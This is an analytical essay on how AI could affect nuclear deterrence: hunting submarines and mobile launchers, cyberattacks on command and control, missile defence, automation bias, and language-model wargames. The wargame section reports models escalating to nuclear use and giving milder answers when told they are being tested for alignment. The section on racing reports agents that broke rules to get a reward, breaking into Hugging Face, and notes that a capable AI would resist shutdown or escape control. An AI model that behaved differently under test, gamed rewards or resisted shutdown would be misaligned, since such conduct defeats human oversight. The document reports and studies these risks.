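Attackers already know where fixed missile silos are, so they mainly need to find submarines and the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. The United States, Russia and China all depend partly on what CSIS, a Washington think tank, calls "a veil of opacity" over their arsenals. John Shanahan, a retired American general, warns that AI might remove it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, he says that a system that could reliably locate submerged missile submarines would reduce a state's confidence that it could retaliate.

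Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the most detailed case that AI could endanger a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that the cost of searching on a large enough scale has protected submarines and mobile launchers, and that AI could cut that cost. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake a submarine leaves on the surface, and satellites with lasers might detect a submarine as deep as 200 metres. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines. The same radar satellites could look for mobile launchers. The United States plans to launch its first satellite for such a radar network in 2028.

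AI already does the kind of work needed to find launchers. Winter-Levy thinks the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. Software that analyzed them all could greatly reduce the area in which a launcher might be. This matters because most public studies assume that the attacker would use its limited supply of nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area.

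The sea is much harder to search. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. A network of drones and sensors would have to cover tens of millions of square miles, including waters near Russia and China, where those states could sabotage it. Even Pimpale's satellites would locate submarines only temporarily, and the lasers would need clear weather.

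The side hiding its weapons can also respond, often cheaply. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. If the open ocean became too dangerous, Fearon reports, submarines could hide in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. On land, crews can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers and drive faster. In a crisis, the hiding side could also attack the satellites overhead, though this would be very provocative. The old precaution of moving under cloud or at night would help less, because radar works in both conditions.

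But states do not always respond in time. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the American navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Even then, the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. Tom Stefanick, an analyst cited by Winter-Levy, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

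### Disabling command and control

An attacker would not have to find every weapon if it could stop the order to fire. Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state warns, orders and restrains its nuclear forces. The American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites that detect missile launches and aircraft that serve as command posts. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to weaken such a network, and the hardest to assess.

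Pimpale thinks hackers are unlikely to take over a warning system outright, but that they could confuse or delay it. A missile fired from a nearby submarine could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess a warning and order a response. With so little time, even a short delay might decide whether missiles left their silos. A delay would matter less for submarines at sea, which could wait to retaliate.

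Fearon's main answer is to isolate nuclear systems much more strictly from outside networks. Where they must use radio, encryption and codes printed on paper would make messages very hard to forge. He also points out that disabled communications can usually be repaired, so an attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the repairs were done.

Hackers would also have trouble testing their methods. They could not try an attack on the real network, because if it were discovered, it might look like the start of a nuclear war. They could test on a model, but its accuracy would depend on their intelligence about a secret network. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which their commanders open if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union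 built a system called Perimeter that could set off retaliation if the leadership stopped communicating, although experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service.

AI has become much better at finding flaws in software, and Pimpale points to Anthropic's Mythos model as evidence. This shows that the danger is real, but it is weak evidence about isolated military systems, whose designs are secret and whose owners can also use AI to find flaws. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could blackmail or brainwash the people who run these systems. He adds that in such a world nuclear weapons might not be among the five biggest problems.

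### Stopping the missiles

Missile defence has to track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them within half an hour. Even a defence whose interceptors usually hit can be very unlikely to stop every missile in a full attack. Suppose the defender fires two interceptors at each of 300 missiles, and each interceptor has an independent 90% chance of hitting. Each missile then has a 1% chance of getting through, so the chance of stopping all 300 is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%.

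If a first strike had already destroyed all but ten, the chance of stopping the rest would be about 90%. A shield that could not stop a full attack might therefore seem useful to a state planning to strike first, and Pimpale thinks this is what makes such a strike feasible. This also explains why Russia and China worry about defences that Americans describe as purely protective.

However, the attacker's ten remaining missiles might carry decoys. If each released nine convincing ones, the shield would need 200 interceptors instead of 20. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but it would have to learn from rivals' missile tests, which the rivals could falsify. A state could also avoid the shield. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. Fearon and Winter-Levy both mention that a state could smuggle bombs into the enemy's country, as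 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields.

The United States is trying to build a national missile shield called Golden Dome. Pimpale compares it to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s plan to put thousands of interceptors in orbit, which the government abandoned because of the cost. Winter-Levy says officials are discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

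Pimpale replies that AI will make such projects much cheaper. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of one more weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the shield is a losing investment. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment about tenfold for the leading country, while a rival without such AI would still pay the old prices.

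Judging by Pimpale's figures, this would be difficult. At two American rocket companies, research and overheads account for roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects savings there, since some satellite components cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. But a tenfold reduction would bring his $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the price of the missile. He also imagines interceptors at a tenth of the missile's price, which would require a hundredfold reduction, and rivals could still add cheap decoys.

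Rivals can also build more missiles, and no treaty now limits how many the largest nuclear powers may deploy. New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired in February 2026. China was never a party to it. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that all three countries are seeking to upgrade their arsenals, and that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since the treaty ended. Without those limits, it is easier to replace weapons that AI threatens, but also easier to build the warheads for a first strike.

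### Does computer science rule out a perfect search?

The most ambitious argument that AI cannot make a splendid first strike possible comes from RAND researcher Edward Geist. In *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), he argues that combining the data from all the necessary sensors may be beyond any computer. Herbert Lin of Stanford University explains the reasoning in his review of the book, titled *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025). According to Lin, each new sensor rules out some false pictures of the battlefield but also adds to the work of combining the data, and the computing power required grows faster than anyone can supply it. Fearon attributes a stronger claim to Geist, that AGI certainly could not solve the problem.

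Claims of this kind usually depend on an unproved assumption about how hard some problems are. Neither Lin nor Fearon names the one that Geist uses, but the most likely candidate is the assumption that P does not equal NP. Suppose several sensors each detect 20 vessels, and a computer has to work out which detections belong to the same vessel. With two sensors, there are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> possible ways to match the detections, but a standard method finds the best one almost at once, so a large number of possibilities does not by itself make the problem hard. With three sensors, there are about 6 × 10<sup>36</sup>. The general problem for three or more sensors is "NP-hard", which means that a fast method for every case would also provide one for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

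"Fast" here means that the time required grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in December 2026. Under a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. AI refuted that hypothesis in October 2026 with a proof that software has checked, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Any version of Geist's claim that relied on the hypothesis has lost that support.

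A version that needs only P ≠ NP still holds, but it gives less protection, because P ≠ NP does not determine how big a problem must be before it becomes unmanageable. If the number of steps is 2<sup>n</sup>, where n is the size of the problem, a machine that performs 10<sup>18</sup> steps a second needs about 40,000 years when n is 100. If it is 2<sup>√n</sup>, the machine needs that long only when n reaches 10,000. Both rates are compatible with P ≠ NP. Complexity theory describes how the work increases as the input grows without limit, as the essayist Gwern explains, so it gives little indication of how hard a search for a dozen submarines would be.

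Lin also urges caution because the proofs concern the worst possible case, which may never arise in a real search, and because a computer can often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work. Armed forces have used approximate methods to track many targets at once for decades. A nearly optimal answer may not be enough for a disarming strike, though, since one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go as far as Geist. His caution seems justified, because complexity theory gives an attacker reason to doubt the results of a search but does not guarantee that the search will fail.

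Geist's argument about missing and false information does not depend on any of these assumptions. If ten trucks look identical to every sensor and only one carries a missile, no computer can work out which one it is, even if P equals NP. The attacker has to hit all ten to be sure of destroying the missile. An attacker facing 100 real launchers and 900 perfect decoys would need 2,000 warheads to aim two at each target, more than New START allowed either side to deploy.

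More data helps an attacker only if it knows which data to trust, and it can't judge that from the data itself. According to Lin, the hiding side has an advantage because it knows its own forces and can test its decoys against simulated attacks. Geist thinks AI would help the hiding side most. But decoys are seldom perfect, and a new type of sensor might distinguish real launchers from fake ones. Even so, a state that works hard at hiding its forces can probably succeed, though some states take years to do so, as the Soviet Union did with its navy.

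### What if AI advances faster than states can adapt?

Most of these replies assume that the threatened state has time to act. Winter-Levy thinks the key question is whether AI gives one side new military advantages faster than the other can adapt. If it does, part of an arsenal may be exposed at times. METR's evidence that AI is speeding up its own development makes this possibility harder to dismiss than it was when Geist wrote.

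The danger also depends on whether the rival notices the new capability. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or a network of sensors across the ocean, and would have years to respond. But if a state suddenly became much better at analysing images it already collected, its rival might not find out, and the state could have an advantage for a time. A hidden advantage seems more likely against mobile launchers than against submarines, because satellites already photograph roads but very few sensors cover the deep ocean.

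An army would still have to trust the new system, change its plans and prepare thousands of steps in secret. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's report of where every Chinese weapon was enough to stake his country on it. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when no other country had nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to moral and political limits, such as the fear of being seen as the aggressor.

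Pimpale thinks those limits could weaken. More accurate missiles can destroy a silo with a much smaller warhead that causes little fallout. He estimates that an attack that would once have killed tens of millions might kill tens of thousands, and governments have started wars of that size. His figure assumes that nearly every part of the attack works and that almost no retaliation follows. A government that doubted either assumption would still have to plan for losing its own cities.

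### Partial gains and the fear of a first strike

AI is much more likely to help a state destroy most of a rival's weapons than all of them. Experts disagree about how much that would matter. The prevailing view among academics is that the United States would gain almost nothing from being able to destroy 90% of Russia's arsenal, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the country. Supporters of "damage limitation", long part of American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. They also think that being able to limit the damage makes American threats more believable.

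Either way, the threatened state has good reason to respond. Fearon considers a planned first strike unlikely even after such gains. He worries more about what states will do to restore their security, and about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. A state that expects 50 of its 100 weapons to survive an attack can wait to find out whether a warning is real. If it expects only five to survive, it has a strong reason to launch before the enemy's missiles land.

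Some of the countermeasures that look safest also make accidents more likely. Trucks that drive faster to avoid detection crash more often. Submarines that use their radios less are harder to find but harder to call back. A government that fears losing communication with its forces may let junior commanders launch without further orders. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), the Bulgarian outlet Fakti's summary of an analysis by Winter-Levy and Lalwani, adds that states may cut the number of steps needed to launch a counterattack.

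Even if the new technology doesn't work, Pimpale expects the mere belief that AI threatens nuclear forces to make states build more weapons, rely more on launching at the first warning, and consider attacking a rival's AI and chip industries. Zatsepina says fear of falling behind is already speeding up military modernisation. Building more weapons is expensive and makes rivals more hostile, but it may restore each side's ability to retaliate. Quicker launch procedures are more dangerous because they leave less time to discover a mistake.

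In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that states that doubt their ability to retaliate may also be the most tempted to hand decisions to machines. He expects them to take more risks with AI in their nuclear forces than states that are confident they could retaliate. He acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test this, since armed forces have only begun to use AI in this area. If he is right, an American advance in finding Chinese launchers could make Beijing rely on automated warning sooner than it otherwise would, and any error in that system would then endanger both countries.

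## Would AI in warning and command make crises escalate?

AI could enter a nuclear crisis in at least five places, including automated warning, and a mistake would have different effects in each.

- In early warning, software reads satellite and radar signals and estimates whether missiles are on their way. A false alarm here can set off everything else.
- In intelligence analysis, it combines images, intercepted messages and other reports into an account of what a rival is doing. Errors here may shape what leaders expect weeks before any alarm.
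- As an adviser, a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which produces text) can draft options or predict a rival's response. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, report that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all made agreements in late 2024 to supply models for American defence and national security work.
- In conventional targeting, AI finds things to hit with non-nuclear weapons. Armed forces already use it this way on a large scale.
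- With launch authority, a machine could order a nuclear strike itself. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision.

Erskine and Miller add automated self-defence as a less obvious route to war. Two navies' underwater drones might react to each other, or a system might respond to a cyberattack on its own, and fighting could begin before any government had decided to fight.

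### From sensor alert to decision

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a new satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Relations were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The computers gave the alert their highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, ground radar showed nothing, and he did not trust the new system. He later called his decision a 50-50 guess. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket flames.

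Petrov could not launch anything himself, but his report determined what his superiors heard, and they would have had only minutes to respond.

His doubts had a sound statistical basis. Suppose a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, an alarm is real only about 1% of the time. In a bad crisis, when the chance is 1 in 1,000, the same alarm is real about half the time. The difference comes entirely from how likely an attack was before the alarm, which no sensor can measure.

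Suppose that Chinese and American forces are fighting near Taiwan, and a Chinese satellite detects four bursts of heat in the Pacific. Within a minute, software classifies them as missiles from a submarine, with 97% confidence. The 97% measures how closely the signal resembles the examples the software learned from, which are tests and simulations because there has never been a nuclear missile attack.

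By the third minute, an intelligence system has linked the alert to radio traffic from American bases, and it reports that a first strike has begun. The system rated the traffic as hostile mainly because it had already received the satellite alert, so its report adds little evidence, but to the officers on duty it looks like independent confirmation. If they start from an even chance of attack and treat the report as new evidence that is ten times more likely in a real attack than in a false alarm, they will put the chance at 91%, when it is still about half.

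In the fifth minute, a language model condenses everything into one page with three options, leaving out the doubts about the radio traffic for lack of space. If the submarine was 2,000 kilometres away, the leader has about five minutes left.

People made every decision, and each step was quicker than it would have been in 1983. But an officer with Petrov's doubts would have had much less raw evidence to base them on.

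Every machine may also have worked properly. Zatsepina distinguishes accidental escalation, which can come from a malfunction, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts as it intended but its rival reads the action as something worse. If the four missiles carried conventional warheads and were heading for a port, the satellite software was right, and the mistake was in interpreting the launch. Zatsepina considers this kind of error a pressing danger.

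### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than it deserves. People may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a danger because no alarm sounded. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier research which found that people made more of these errors with systems that were always highly accurate than with systems whose accuracy varied.

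Better software may not solve this problem. Suppose an improved system cuts false alarms in the example above from one night in 1,000 to one in 100,000. False alarms would then come about once in 270 years instead of once in just under three, which is a very large gain in safety. But an alarm on a quiet night would still be false about half the time, and the officers on duty would probably never have seen a false one.

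People can also wrongly reject a correct machine output, a mistake known as algorithm aversion. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result. A human check is therefore not always a safeguard, although Petrov was right to overrule his computer.

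Kahn and colleagues ran an experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy. Each cadet identified a target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. This suggests that training helps, but the evidence is limited. The cadets were volunteers who took a survey of about 12 minutes for a little course credit, and they were not in danger. In combat, the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter despite their training.

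### Language models in simulated wars

Researchers can study the advice of language models more easily than secret warning systems, because they can put the models in invented crises and count the actions they choose. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) simulated 14 days of interaction between eight fictional nations, all played by the same model in each run. The nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times. They did not tell the models that it was a simulation.

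All five models escalated, even when the game began without any conflict. Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and the average for GPT-3.5 rose from about 10 to 26 in the peaceful scenario. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched a nuclear attack, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in roughly 0.2% of their actions. But a version of GPT-4 without safety training, which once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it," chose nuclear attack about 7% of the time.

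Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, was one of the researchers. "The AI is always playing Curtis LeMay," she told Politico, a remark The Decoder repeated. LeMay was an American general known for his aggressive views during the Cold War. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) describes games at Hoover that appear to be this same experiment, so they should not count as separate evidence.

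Schneider also worked on the best comparison with human experts, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). In it, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Each team first decided how much freedom to give a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused casualties among Chinese militia crews, and the team had to choose a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times for each set-up.

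GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. In the first move, the models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. The simulated advisers hardly argued with one another. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious weakness in a tool meant to predict how particular leaders would behave.

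Developers have since replaced all of these models. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash as opposing leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time.

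Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on the battlefield, appeared in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which a rule simulating accidents raised to the top of the scale. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. When one side took a nuclear step, which could be just a threat, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

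GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every game. With one, it used them in every game and won three-quarters of the time. Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from other differences between the scenarios, but a model that seemed safe in one kind of crisis was dangerous in another.

The accident rule gave each nuclear-level action a 5–15% chance of being one to three steps more extreme than intended. At 10% per action, the chance of at least one accident in ten actions is 65%. Payne invented these numbers, but in real crises too, the chance of an accident grows with each action, which is a reason to end them quickly even if every leader is cautious.

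A much larger test later in 2026 found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models from American and Chinese developers to choose among fixed options, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. They chose nuclear use in less than 2%.

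Part of the gap between the two studies arises because Payne counted games, each of which contained about 31 decisions. If a player had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon at every decision, 47% of such games would include nuclear use. The rest of the gap must have another cause, and the rules of Payne's game are an obvious candidate.

### What do these games measure?

In Payne's game, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a side that lost enough territory lost the game. A model that kept refusing to escalate would therefore usually lose, as GPT-5.2 did in the games without deadlines. Some scenarios also included a warning that the players' opportunity might not come again. The 95% figure therefore partly reflects the models' ability to work out how to win.

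League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran simulations without such rules. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gave AI players a border dispute between nuclear powers and let them set their own goals and describe their moves freely. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, so the results justify a proper experiment but don't settle the question. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also describes simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited, and which most often ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

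Another possible cause is the text that models learn from. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) points out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, with much less on how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on it, and keep their doubts private. A model trained on public documents would learn the threats without the doubts. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games provide evidence about language models and very little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis.

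Small changes in wording can also alter the results. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of Rivera's experiment with one small model. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57% and nuclear attacks disappeared. They see this as a reason not to restrict military use of language models. But if one added sentence can make a model's advice less escalatory, another could presumably make it more so, and the leader reading the advice might not know which instructions the staff had used. Some models also recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite.

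Models may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 recent models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from about 21 to about 7 when he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and every model's score fell. The chance of winning had the largest influence on 17 of the models before he added the sentence, and civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 afterwards. A reassuring result from a safety test is therefore weak evidence about what the same model would advise in a military headquarters if the model was told it was being tested, though the study does not prove that any model was deceiving him.

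None of these games had real stakes, and only Lamparth and colleagues compared the models directly with experts, so the games are a poor guide to how often an AI adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. They are much better evidence that its advice would be unreliable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, with the options in a different order each time, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. DeepSeek's model gave a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear answers to 42% of the questions. A leader in a crisis would probably see only one answer and would not know whether a different order would have changed it.

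### AI in actual wars

In the wars of 2025 and 2026, the best-documented role for AI was in conventional targeting. The American armed forces use the Maven Smart System, which combines images and other data to identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an Army corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff during the Iraq war. In the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks, or about one every four minutes.

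The essay found no link between AI and the decision to start that war. The war also did not show how a nuclear-armed enemy would react to attacks at that speed, since Iran had no nuclear weapons. China does, and its DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If American forces used software to find DF-26 launchers and destroyed them within minutes, Beijing might conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun.

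Hirsh reports that this troubles experts most, because decisions about conventional and nuclear targets are becoming harder to separate. In the same article, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists said in September 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether AI should be part of nuclear command and control.

### Could people make worse decisions because of AI?

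AI Frontiers argues that researchers have spent too much effort on the fear that a machine will launch nuclear weapons. Political leaders do not give away a decision this important, and in China only the head of the Communist Party can order a launch. Armed forces want AI to find and strike moving targets quickly, whereas nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. A study of more than 9,000 AI project requests published by the Chinese armed forces found none about nuclear decisions.

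The study of Chinese requests is weak evidence, because a government would be unlikely to advertise such a project. Leaders also have some reason to delegate. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat can be more believable when it is backed by an automated system, because humans have less control. Still, the essay is probably right that no leader will knowingly hand over the decision to launch.

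It is less convincing when it dismisses AI advice on the same grounds. A confident leader may well ignore AI advice that contradicts his own view, but the leader in the Taiwan example above reads a page from his staff and cannot see how much of it came from software or what the software left out.

The essay's main claim is that AI will lead people to make worse decisions. Faked images have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. Leaders may also misjudge what AI can do. Before 1914, many believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured whoever attacked first. That belief helped hurry Europe into a war that became a stalemate in the trenches. According to AI Frontiers, a similar belief about AI exists today.

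The other concern is that leaders could have less time to decide. They have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and respond. According to the essay, hypersonic glide weapons, which use AI to manoeuvre around defences, could cut this to less than ten. AI seems to be a minor cause of this reduction, since the weapons' flight path matters more. Satellites can also still detect the rocket that launches them. However, the concern about haste does not depend on any particular weapon. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first few days and later dropped them, but a leader with only eight minutes would have to choose from the first options proposed.

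AI could also give leaders more time. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and analysts need ten to assess the warning, the leader has 15 minutes to decide. Software that did the same work in two minutes would leave 23. Modern software might have recognised the reflected sunlight that Soviet satellites mistook for missiles in 1983, and checked the warning against radar within seconds. The extra time helps only if governments use it to think rather than to launch sooner.

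The hope that AI will help rivals understand each other has less support so far. In Payne's games without deadlines, Claude predicted its opponents' moves quite well, with an average error of 85 points on a scale up to 1,000. Under deadlines, the models failed to predict the most important moves. Gemini twice noted that GPT-5.2 tended to make threats without acting on them, and predicted restraint just before a nuclear attack. Predictions based on past behaviour are least reliable when a desperate government does something new.

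Real crises would add problems that the games leave out. Zatsepina points out that many nuclear near-misses may still be secret, so a model would learn from an incomplete record with no sign of the gaps. Russia and Western countries also understand deterrence differently, and systems built on different assumptions could misread each other's signals.

The surest way to gain time is to have a secure second strike, which does not require AI. It lets a leader wait to see whether any warheads land. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, waiting about half an hour would have shown that there was no attack.

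## Does racing to build advanced AI first make a state safer?

Leaders may feel unable to wait while a rival builds far better AI, and some people in Washington and in American AI companies have concluded that the safest course is to build it first. Racing here means speeding up work on AGI or superintelligence to finish before a rival, and accepting less caution to do so. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) distinguishes this from an ordinary effort to stay ahead in technology. The United States could protect its lead in chips and sell AI worldwide without a crash programme for superintelligence.

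### The case for racing

Aschenbrenner makes the best-known argument for racing. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage and, if he is right, the loser of a race would be at the winner's mercy. He fears that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. He also thinks a lead would give a country more time. As Rendall and colleagues summarise his plan, the country could use part of its lead for extra safety work at the most dangerous stage and still finish first. It could then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

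Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants American companies to slow down, but he reasons similarly about China. In an essay that Qian quotes, he writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, so they should keep it as large as possible. If the lead is six and a half months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, American companies could work at half speed for 13 months before China caught up. They might have longer, because Chinese companies would have less American progress to copy.

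Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. A state that races for a lead so that it can slow down later therefore has no set point at which to do so. A common proposal for widening the lead is to use AI to speed up AI research, but that is the kind of progress a slowdown is meant to make safer.

A government might race even if it admitted that its own AI could escape control. Katzke and Futerman oppose racing, but they give this example. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that they would lose control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control, racing halves the risk.

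That result depends on treating Chinese dominance and losing control of AI as equally bad. If Chinese dominance counts as a harm of 1 and losing control as a harm of 3, and China would face the same 10% risk of disaster, then racing has an expected harm of 0.30 and holding back has an expected harm of 0.24. The physicist Arthur Compton would have rated losing control as far worse than that. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

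### What a race could cost

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: a rival might overtake the country that started it, the race might provoke a war, and people might lose control of the AI.

A country that declares a race may turn a rival with other priorities into a serious competitor, with no guarantee of winning. Secrecy gives limited protection. Even the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, leaked key information to the Soviet Union.

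The belief that motivates the race, that superintelligence would be decisive, also gives the side that is behind a reason to attack before the other side finishes. Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader can avoid this only if its rival does not understand the stakes, cannot see how far the leader has got, or thinks it can still win. But a rival that does not understand the stakes is not racing, so there is no need to race against it. A programme that needs enormous data centres is hard to hide. And if the rival thinks it can still win, the leader probably lacks the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time.

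Loss of control has no close precedent in earlier arms races. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding results, and a system can learn to get the reward in ways nobody intended. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence that current systems sometimes knowingly break rules to get the reward. A far more capable system would have a reason to resist being switched off, whatever its goal, because it could not achieve that goal afterwards. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50% or higher.

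A race increases the risk of losing control of an advanced AI because safety work takes time, and whoever skips it may finish first. Katzke and Futerman add that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it if it escaped control. The AI would probably have to improve very fast to gain such an advantage before rivals caught up, which would leave little time to develop ways to control it.

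They criticize the case for racing on its own assumptions, without arguing that those assumptions are true. If superintelligence gave only a modest advantage, racing would be less necessary and less dangerous, and their argument does not show which effect would be larger.

Winning the race could also harm the winning state. The few officials or executives who controlled a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their own country that the country had over others, which would make a coup much easier. Aschenbrenner trusts American institutions to prevent this, but a project that had to be fast and secret would leave little room for public oversight.

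His plan to use part of the lead for safety might work, but it also depends on a government that would do so. Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human aims. China would also have to refrain from attacking, and then either accept American terms or be defeated without unbearable losses for the United States.

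### A game for two states

Whether a state gains from racing depends on how likely a disaster is and on what the other state does. Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning and so gets 5 on average. Any race, by one state or both, has a probability d of ending in a disaster that leaves both with −20 instead.

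| Chance of disaster (d) | Both hold back | State that races alone | Its restrained rival | Each state if both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 10% | 6 | 7 | −2 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 6 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
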